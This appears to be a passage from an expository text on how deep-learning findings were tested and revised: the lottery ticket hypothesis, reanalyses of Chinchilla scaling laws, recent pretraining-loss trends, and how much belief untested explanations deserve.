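Moderately pruned to 21% of its weights, LeNet even reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept this mask but drew new random initial weights. The network then took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the mask alone could not explain the ticket's success.

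"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also offered an untested conjecture that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. The pruning experiments show that a subnetwork can learn alone, but they do not test whether SGD relies on it when the rest of the network is present.

The last two rows of the table were an early sign that the claim would have to change for larger networks. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, the procedure found no winning tickets in ResNet-20 or VGG-19, and the original starting weights were no better than new ones. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets by using warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, but could not explain why it was necessary. ResNet-20 also needed a lower final rate.

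### Ordinary learning rates and larger networks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, had found that many pruned networks train well from new random weights. To see why Frankle and Carbin had found the opposite, they compared original and new starting weights at two learning rates, with five runs of each. These are some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies after a single round of pruning:

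| Network | Learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original weights | Pruned, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 80% pruned | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16, 80% pruned | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16, 95% pruned | 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.18% | 93.05% |
| VGG-16, 95% pruned | 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| ResNet-50, 80% pruned | 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50, 80% pruned | 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

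At the lower learning rate, 0.01, the original weights gave an advantage of 0.7 to 1.2 points. At the usual rate, 0.1, the advantage was at most 0.14 points, which is within the variation between runs. The lower rate also made every network less accurate, so pruned networks with new weights trained at 0.1 beat the winning tickets trained at 0.01. When Liu and colleagues pruned whole filters instead of single weights, the original weights did not help at either rate.

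Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tried the experiment on larger networks in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*. They pruned 50% to 98% of the weights in ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and in a transformer that translated English into German. At each level of pruning, they made five masks for the transformer and trained five copies with each mask. For ResNet-50, they made three masks and trained three copies with each. The retrained networks never matched networks pruned gradually during training, and the gap widened with more pruning. Gale and colleagues thought the likely reason was the size of the models and the difficulty of the tasks.

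This was an inexact replication because each mask came from a single run with gradual pruning instead of repeated rounds of resetting. But the difference probably does not explain the failure, because Frankle and Carbin's own procedure soon failed on ResNet-50 too.

### Resetting to slightly later weights

Frankle and Carbin, with Dziugaite and one other researcher, tried to repair the hypothesis in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They called the earlier fixes "brittle" and looked for what those fixes had in common. Warmup lowers the learning rate only at the beginning of training, so perhaps pruned networks were especially sensitive to the noise of SGD in their first few steps. If so, a subnetwork that skipped those steps should train successfully at the ordinary learning rate.

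They therefore trained the full network for $k$ steps and saved the weights, $W_k$. After pruning, they reset the surviving weights to $W_k$ instead of $W_0$. In the revised hypothesis, the matching subnetwork is $m \odot W_k$, and $k$ must be much smaller than the total number of steps.

On CIFAR-10, resetting the weights to their values at step 100 was enough for VGG-19, and step 500 was enough for ResNet-20, with no change to the learning rate. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy with 20% of its weights when reset to epoch 6 of 90. When reset to its starting weights, the same network lost accuracy as it was pruned, just as it did with new random weights. The experiments took over 7,000 training runs, about 600 of them on ImageNet.

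### Joining two copies with a straight line

The same team then developed a separate test of sensitivity to noise, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). They made two copies of a network at step $k$ and trained both to the end, with the examples in a different order and different random alterations to the pictures. If the final weights are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the points on the straight line between them are

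$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)W_1 + \alpha W_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

They measured the error at 30 points along the line. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at the two ends. They called a network stable if its barrier averaged less than 2 percentage points over three sets of starting weights, with three pairs of runs for each.

Two networks can behave identically and still have a high barrier between them. The network with two weights that predicts ripeness from yellowness has a loss of $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero at both (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). Halfway between them, both weights are 5.05 and the loss is about 600. The loss is also zero at (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8), but halfway between those points it rises only to about 0.0002. A low barrier therefore suggests that both copies ended up in the same region, whatever order they saw the data in.

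| Network | Accuracy lost by the pruned network when reset to step 0 | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.1 points | Start | Start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | Step 500 | Step 2,000 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 5 | Epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | Epoch 6 | Epoch 28 |

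Only LeNet was stable from the start, and only LeNet had a winning ticket at step 0. In the other four networks, the pruned version began to match the full network's accuracy at about the same value of $k$ at which it became stable.

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which might have lowered the barrier. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the full CIFAR-10 networks by giving every copy a complete training run, no matter how late they made it, and the barriers hardly changed.

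*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) later repeated the test on a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, and again found that the loss along the line was lower when the runs split later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls the test a standard way to compare runs that branch from the same saved network.

### A rescue or a new prediction

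Researchers can nearly always save a failed claim by adding a condition. If the failure is the only evidence for the condition, adding it does no more than protect the claim. A better condition also predicts the result of another measurement that could have contradicted it.

Frankle and Carbin rescued the claim with lower learning rates and warmup. They adjusted these settings for each network until tickets appeared, and the adjustments didn't help predict what the next network would need.

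Resetting to later weights could have been another way to rescue the claim, because it adds a number, $k$, that experimenters can adjust until the result is good. If $k$ is large enough, the claim is trivial, since a fully trained network can be pruned without losing accuracy. Frankle and colleagues require $k$ to be small but do not say how small, and the values that worked ranged from 0.1% to 7% of training.

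The stability test makes the repair more than an ad hoc fix. It finds the right $k$ by comparing two copies of the pruned network with each other, without using the full network's accuracy. It also gave a new result about the earlier fixes, low learning rates and warmup, which Frankle and Carbin had chosen only because they produced tickets. If tickets depend on stability, those settings should also make the pruned networks stable from step 0, and they did in all four cases tested (ResNet-20 and VGG-16, each with a low rate and with warmup). *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) cites a later study in which lower learning rates and warmup also made ordinary networks more stable.

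I would therefore count this as a repair that predicts something new, but the evidence has limits. Frankle and colleagues published the prediction together with the result, so readers cannot tell whether the prediction came first. Stability did not guarantee accuracy, since randomly pruned versions of LeNet were stable but less accurate. The two values of $k$ also coincided only at some levels of pruning, which in ResNet-20 meant when 13% to 51% of the weights remained. With more than 80% remaining, even random pruning did no harm, and with less than 13%, no value of $k$ they tried was enough.

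The repair also removed part of the original idea, because after $k$ steps the weights are no longer random and the subnetwork has not won a lottery at initialisation. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead.

### Using the mask with new starting weights

In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested another prediction about why a mask fails with new starting weights. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the banana network, along with their weights, does not change its outputs. Two networks with different seeds may therefore learn similar neurons in different positions, and a mask made for one would prune the wrong weights in the other. If so, rearranging the mask to match the order of the second network's neurons should help.

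Researchers trained two full networks, matched the neurons whose activations were most alike, and rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the rearranged mask gave better accuracy than the original at all four layer widths they tried, and the difference grew with more pruning. This experiment directly changed the supposed cause, and it suggests that a good mask does not depend on one lucky set of starting weights. But the rearranged mask still did badly when training started from step 0, so it also needed weights from slightly later in training.

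Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, ask what a winning ticket preserves. In their artificial task, they could identify the feature each part of the network would learn to compute. The winning tickets kept the parts that started close to their final features and interfered little with one another. This would explain why some starting weights are lucky, but it has so far been shown only in a toy model.

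### What survives, and the gap for language models

The claim that held up on larger networks is that image networks contain small subnetworks that can match the full network if they start from weights saved early in training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* accepts that the phenomenon is widespread but notes that finding these subnetworks before training is very hard. The experiments identified each subnetwork only after training the full network, so the method does not reduce the compute needed for training. The conjecture that SGD finds subnetworks with lucky initial weights remains untested.

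The revised claim has some support outside image networks. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that earlier studies found tickets in transformers by resetting weights to values reached after training had begun. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a related claim about fine-tuning. It finds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, changes only a small share of the weights, and that training those weights alone produces nearly the same final model.

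Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a random 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, using mathematics and sorting tasks. For nearly all of the 20 random subsets, this worked at least as well as training every weight, although any two subsets shared almost no weights. Performance collapsed only when they trained less than about 0.01% of the weights.

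Adewuyi and colleagues froze the 99% of the weights they did not train instead of removing them, so the models kept everything they had learned in pre-training. The original hypothesis is about networks that learn from scratch with most of their weights missing. If almost any choice of weights works, the pre-trained models have no special ticket to find, but networks trained from scratch still might.

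Nobody seems to have published a test of that on language model pre-training since 2025. Fifteen rounds of pruning would cost over $7 billion for a model like Grok 4, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of one training run. The test should be feasible for models as small as those in the Pythia replication.

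## Compute-optimal scaling: checking results that few can afford to repeat

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can use it to train a larger model or to train a smaller one for longer. To decide how to divide it, researchers fit a scaling law to many small runs and extrapolate to the large run they can afford only once. The best-known study trained over 400 language models, the largest with 16 billion weights. Few outsiders could repeat the study, but several have checked its result using the published figures and tables. They found mistakes, but the main conclusion held.

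### The best split of a fixed budget

Let $N$ be the number of weights in a language model and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), proposed this formula for the final loss:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

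Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a budget of $C$ operations requires $6ND = C$. Replacing $D$ with $C/6N$ leaves a formula with only $N$ to choose:

$$L = E + AN^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to $N$ is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}$$

At this point, 1% more weights would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

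$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{1-a}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $G = (\alpha A/\beta B)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The exponent $a$ determines how the best model size grows with the budget. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $a$ is 0.5, and weights and tokens should grow at the same rate. If extra weights reduce the loss more slowly than extra data does, $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, and the model has to grow faster than the data.

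The table applies the formula to a budget of 5.9×10²³ operations. The formula's constants come from a later fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): $E$ = 1.817, $A$ = 482, $\alpha$ = 0.348, $B$ = 2,085 and $\beta$ = 0.366.

| Weights | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
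| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The exact optimum is 73 billion weights and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to the middle row. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. A model with the best split between weights and tokens could match the loss in the bottom row using about 54% of the compute.

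### Kaplan's answer and Hoffmann's

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the first influential estimate of how the optimal model size grows with compute. They found that it grows as compute raised to a power of about 0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5.

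| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent $a$ | 0.73 | About 0.5 |
| Weights, with 100 times the compute | 29 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens, with 100 times the compute | 3.5 times as many | 10 times as many |

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their answer with a large, expensive run. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. As they had predicted beforehand, it did better than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many weights and took about as much compute to train. But one comparison between two models cannot determine an exponent, and the data they used to estimate it were not public.

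Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent relating optimal model size to compute. In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the best model for each compute budget. In the second, they held the budget fixed, varied the model size and fitted a parabola to the losses. In the third, they fitted the whole loss formula to all the runs at once. The first two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49, but the third gave 0.454. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the third method's constants imply about 70 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale, over three times the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

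### Getting the data out of a picture

Besiroglu and colleagues, all at Epoch AI, suspected that the third fit was wrong. Hoffmann's team had not released the losses of individual runs, but had plotted each run as a dot whose position gave the model's size and training compute and whose colour gave the loss. The plot was a vector graphic, which stores each dot's coordinates, so Besiroglu's team could read the positions from the file and match the colours to the scale beside the plot. The scale had only 256 colours, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

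They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had unusually high losses and very little data for their model size. Refitting the formula to the other 240 gave an exponent of 0.513 and about 20 tokens per weight. These results agree with the first two methods and with Chinchilla itself, so the disagreement among the three methods was only apparent.

The published uncertainty was the clearest sign of a mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent from their third method lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from the 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so one as narrow as the published interval would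 require 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, while Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500.

One of the researchers who led the original study later confirmed the cause. The program that fitted the formula adjusted the constants step by step and stopped when further steps barely reduced the error. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too soon. It also stopped too soon during bootstrapping, leaving the constants close to their starting values, so every refit gave nearly the same answer.

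Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. The paper printed $\beta$ as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.2849 in comments left in the paper's source file. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty 13% too large. Using the unrounded constants removed about 87% of the difference in fit between the two sets of constants, but the remaining difference was still far too large to be due to chance.

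In June 2026, Sun and Xiao repeated the check in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using software that reads such files automatically. They decoded 115 runs from a plot that shows loss as height instead of colour, which avoids the imprecision of the colour scale. Their exponent was about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, so the wide interval was not a result of reading the figure badly.

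Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap refit from the finished fit instead of from scratch. They call this a common shortcut and say only that it might have been used. It probably complements the confirmed cause. Starting from the finished fit should do little harm if the program then searches properly, but a program that stops too soon will stay close to where it started.

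### Counting the weights

The number of weights in each model was also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had published the dimensions and sizes of 50 models, so anyone could recalculate the sizes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that sizes calculated with the standard formula differed from the published ones for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Changing a 4 to a 5 in the formula for one type of layer reproduced 44 of the 50 published sizes.

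Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling law with all three sets of model sizes, using the code from Besiroglu and colleagues. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per weight for each set. It fell by about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute with the published sizes, and by about 0.6 with the sizes recalculated from the standard formula. The recalculated sizes therefore made the 20-to-1 rule slightly more consistent, but the estimates were too uncertain to be sure of this difference.

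They then distorted the sizes to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, because the constant $A$ changed to compensate. Adding the same number to every size, or subtracting it, had a much larger effect. As this number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted $\alpha$ rose from 0.20 to 0.48. For comparison, the smallest model had 42 million weights.

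A worked example shows why a constant error matters so much. Suppose the size penalty really falls with an exponent of 0.35, and a researcher leaves 40 million weights out of every count. If $c$ is the number left out, the exponent that the researcher sees near a counted size of $N$ is

$$0.35 \times \frac{N}{N+c}$$

The table shows what happens when the researcher doubles the counted size.

| Weights counted | Actual weights | Fall in size penalty | Apparent exponent |
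|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 million | 50 to 60 million | 6.2% | 0.09 |
| 100 to 200 million | 140 to 240 million | 17.2% | 0.27 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 1.04 to 2.04 billion | 21.0% | 0.34 |
| 10 to 20 billion | 10.04 to 20.04 billion | 21.5% | 0.35 |

In the top row, the count doubles but the model grows by only a fifth, so the extra weights seem to have very little effect. In the bottom row, the weights left out of the count hardly matter. A single exponent fitted mostly to small models will therefore be too low, and extrapolating from it to large models will be misleading.

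Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding weights, which convert each token into a list of numbers. These weights grow with the width of the model, but they make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song identified this omission as a main cause of the disagreement. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, including the embedding weights raised Pearce and Song's fitted $\alpha$ from 0.135 to 0.366. If $\beta$ is 0.366, as in the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, these two values of $\alpha$ give exponents $a$ of 0.73 and 0.50, the same as the two published answers. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the $\beta$ comes from different runs, but it shows that the choice of whether to count embedding weights can produce the whole disagreement.

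In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues tested other causes. They trained small models the way Kaplan's team had, reproduced the high exponent, and then corrected one thing at a time. Their result agreed with Hoffmann's once they had counted the compute used by the last layer, shortened a warmup period that had taken up too much of the smaller models' training, and tuned the optimiser's settings for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during training, but Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential to explaining the difference.

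The two accounts overlap because both involve weights in the input or output layers that Kaplan's team did not count. Neither includes an exact breakdown of how much each cause contributed to the original result. But in both accounts, the disagreement comes from how researchers counted weights and trained the models, not from a real difference in how language models scale.

### Parabolas that miss the minimum

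The work on extracted data had corrected Hoffmann's third method and seemed to confirm the second, which many laboratories now use. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the second method is also biased. In this method, a researcher trains models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets. For each budget, the researcher plots loss against the logarithm of model size, fits a parabola and takes its lowest point as the best size. But the true curve is usually steeper on one side than the other, and because a parabola is symmetric, its lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true minimum.

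Czech and colleagues demonstrated this on noiseless losses calculated from a known formula. When $\alpha$ equalled $\beta$, the method was exact. With Hoffmann's published exponents and sizes from one-sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times the optimum, it underestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 5% at every budget. With exponents of 0.46 and 0.15, the underestimate was about 23%. Testing a narrower range of sizes nearly removes the bias, but the losses then differ so little that noise affects the result more.

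They also recovered the data that Meta had used to choose the size of Llama 3 405B, an open language model with 405 billion weights. The parabola method's estimate of the optimal number of training tokens was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the whole formula. If the direct fit is right, the mistake wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million at the prices they assumed, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

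In a simulation using a formula like Llama 3's, the bias from the parabola's shape wasted only 0.2%. The larger problem was that, at some budgets, the model sizes Meta tested were not centred on the best one, or the curve was too flat to locate a minimum. When Czech and colleagues removed such data, the two methods agreed almost exactly. On Hoffmann's data, the same clean-up reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5% of Chinchilla's budget, so the methods still differed there.

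### Seeds, and formulas that fit equally well

Most scaling studies train one model for each combination of size and data, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed. The few outliers in the PolyPythias replication suggest that training only one model is usually safe, but not always. Giving less weight to large errors when fitting the curve, as Hoffmann's fit did, can reduce the effect of outliers, but it cannot identify an outlier that happens to lie near the expected curve.

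Variation in loss between seeds matters more near the optimum, where the loss curve is flat. In the worked example for Chinchilla's budget, doubling or halving the number of weights, and adjusting the amount of data to keep to the budget, raises the loss by only about 0.005. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a standard deviation of about 0.008 between seeds for a model with 300 million weights. If large models vary as much, an estimate of the best size from a single run at each size could easily be off by a factor of two. At one ten-thousandth of the budget, the same error in size raises the loss by 0.02 to 0.03, which is easier to detect. Small runs therefore locate their own optimum more precisely than large ones do, but their results must be extrapolated much further.

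Extrapolation can go wrong even when a formula fits every run. Consider two formulas for how loss depends on compute, with compute measured in units of the smallest run:

$$L_1 = 1.80 + C^{-0.2}, \qquad L_2 = 1.75 + 1.044\,C^{-0.181}$$

From 1 to 1,000 units, the losses predicted by the two formulas never differ by more than 0.008, about the standard deviation between seeds. But reaching a loss of 1.88 would take about 305,000 units under the first formula and about 100,000 under the second. A formula with a lower floor and a slower approach to it predicts nearly the same losses as one with a higher floor and a faster approach, until the runs get close to the floor.

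In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this problem on four sets of real runs, including those that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered and those behind Llama 3. They fitted the formula in the usual way, searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated all of these fits to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

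Part of this range comes from poor fitting, because the usual procedure had missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. Mlodozeniec and Frei devised a search guaranteed to come close to the best fit. It divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any constants in each box could give, and discards the box if that error is larger than the error of the best fit found so far. The results remain ambiguous even with this guarantee. On artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75 in the compute required.

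These results concern how much compute a given loss requires, which depends heavily on the unknown loss floor $E$. The best ratio of tokens to weights does not depend directly on $E$, which may be why it has held up in so many reanalyses. A developer can know fairly well how to divide a compute budget between weights and tokens without knowing what loss will result.

### When the formula itself is wrong

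So far, everyone had assumed that size and data contribute separate penalties. In Hoffmann's formula, extra data reduces the loss by the same amount whether the model is tiny or huge. Kaplan's formula had let the two interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined the two approaches by adding one exponent, $k$:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)^k$$

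With $k = 1$ this is Hoffmann's formula. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, fitted it to Farseer, a public set of 404 runs, and to 134 runs of their own. The best-fitting value of $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45, so size and data interacted. They also estimated the interaction directly from the losses, without assuming either formula, and found that increasing both together helped more than the separate effects would suggest.

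Both formulas fitted well inside the range of the data. On Farseer, Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss. The table shows the average errors, as a percentage of the actual loss, on runs that Videau and colleagues held back.

| Runs to predict | Hoffmann's formula | With the extra exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, within the range | 0.77% | 0.41% |
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
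| Farseer, more data | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, far beyond both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Meta's runs, far beyond both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

Even a 1% error is substantial, since in the worked example Chinchilla would have lost about as much by being four times too large. The evidence for the new formula is weakest where it matters most. The formula was barely better on Farseer's far runs, and the large improvement in the last row is based on only three models. It also gave no real advantage on Hoffmann's original data, where $k$ was close to 1.

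The choice of formula can change the recommended number of tokens per weight as well as the forecast. On Farseer, the new formula implies that this ratio should fall as budgets grow, while Hoffmann's implies that it should stay almost constant. One order of magnitude beyond the data, the two recommendations differ about tenfold. Direct estimates from the losses support the falling ratio. On Meta's own runs, however, the new formula implies a rising ratio. The direction seems to depend on the data and the architecture, so 20 tokens per weight is a good summary of Hoffmann's experiments but not a universal rule.

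The Farseer runs used for fitting took about 5×10²² operations, less than a tenth of Chinchilla's training. Videau and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with a tenth of that compute. They trained small models on varying amounts of data, and models of varying sizes on little data. With this cheaper set, the new formula's error on Farseer's far runs was 1.5%, compared with 9.8% for Hoffmann's. If this result holds elsewhere, many university groups could afford to measure a scaling law themselves.

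### Extrapolating while the methods change

A scaling law predicts what more compute would achieve if the architecture, data and optimiser stayed the same, but developers change all of them over several years. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives pre-training losses for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Outsiders could now see how the loss of one developer's models had actually changed over four years.

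METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of 13 models on the same held-out text, taken from OpenAI's own code, against the models' release dates. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line for another nine months gives a fall of 0.017, whereas the second line falls by 0.117 over the same period.

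Under Hoffmann's formula, steady growth in compute would not produce the acceleration. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. As the loss approaches the floor, each further tenfold increase removes less, so the yearly improvement should slow. Either compute grew much faster than before, or the methods improved, or both.

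In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that both changed for mundane reasons. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep line would then reflect a period of catching up, and it could flatten again. gw offers this as a baseline for judging other explanations, not as an established fact. It fits the timing of the break well, but so would any other change OpenAI made that winter.

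The measurements may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, but adds that GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that the published losses may not correct for this. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the change cannot have caused a break in 2026. But if the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later progress look faster.

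A plot of loss against release date cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would take each model's compute, number of weights and number of tokens, or a new run that used the 2025 methods with the 2026 budget. A second developer's record may help a little. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that loss excludes everything the model later learns from reinforcement learning.

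## How much to believe an explanation that has not been tested

Many explanations of training, like the catching-up account of OpenAI's pre-training losses, start out supported by some facts but without an experiment that distinguishes them from the alternatives. We can use probability theory to work out how much belief such facts can justify.

### Likelihood ratios

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher gives a new explanation a probability of 0.3 before seeing any results (the prior). If the explanation is true, networks trained with a certain method will learn faster with a probability of 0.9. But several rival explanations imply the same thing, so the probability of faster learning is 0.8 even if the explanation is false. The researcher runs the experiment, and the networks do learn faster. The new probability of the explanation (the posterior) is

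$$\frac{0.3\times 0.9}{0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.8}=\frac{0.27}{0.83}\approx 0.33$$

To find the probability that the explanation is true given the result, divide the chance that the explanation is true and the result appears by the total chance that the result appears. That total includes the chance that the result appears even though the explanation is false. Here the experiment came out as predicted, but the result hardly changed the probability that the explanation is true.

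The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the odds on the explanation by this ratio raises them from 0.43 to 0.48. The ratio is much larger when an experiment produces a result that the explanation predicts and its rivals do not.

| Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief if it appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals predict it too | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
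| Rivals do not predict it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Ten results of the first kind would raise belief to only 0.58, even if they were independent, and results from similar networks seldom are.

The probability of the result if the explanation is false is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on every rival explanation, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose someone proposes a new rival that also gives the second result a probability of 0.9, and the researcher decides that this rival should have had a prior of 0.2. Belief in the original explanation then falls from 0.79 to 0.54 without any new experiment. The early evidence for the covariate shift explanation of batch normalisation had this weakness. Faster training seemed to support that explanation until Santurkar and colleagues proposed smoothness, which would also make training faster.

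### Tests that a false claim would fail

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges evidence without using priors. She holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed were it false, and she calls such a test severe. The first experiment in the table is not severe, because a false explanation would pass it 80% of the time. The second is fairly severe, because a false explanation would pass it only 10% of the time.

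Severity depends on the whole procedure, including any attempts the researcher doesn't report. Suppose the researcher tries the second experiment at five learning rates and reports a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, a false explanation now passes 41% of the time. Someone who uses priors and knows about all five attempts would raise their belief to only 0.51, instead of 0.79. But a reader who sees only the successful run can't do either calculation correctly. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering the experiment, which means publishing their prediction and planned analysis before running it.

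The two approaches give different results for implausible claims. Suppose the joke theory about prime-numbered weights had a prior of one in a thousand and then passed the second experiment. Its probability would still be below one in a hundred, yet on Mayo's account it would have passed a fairly severe test. The approaches also differ on explanations that have faced no severe test. Such an explanation has no support in Mayo's sense, but a researcher may still give it a probability of 0.3 and plan accordingly. These judgments are compatible, because the probability is for deciding what to bet on, while Mayo's standard is for judging what has been shown. A researcher can act on a hunch and still label it as speculation in print, as Lipton and Steinhardt ask.

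### Where a prior can come from

Some signs of a good theory are visible before any experiment. Biderman and colleagues take a list of them from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. A good theory makes accurate predictions, doesn't contradict itself, agrees with other accepted theories, reaches beyond the facts that prompted it, needs few independent assumptions, and leads to new discoveries. (Kuhn listed five criteria, because he counted both kinds of consistency as one.)

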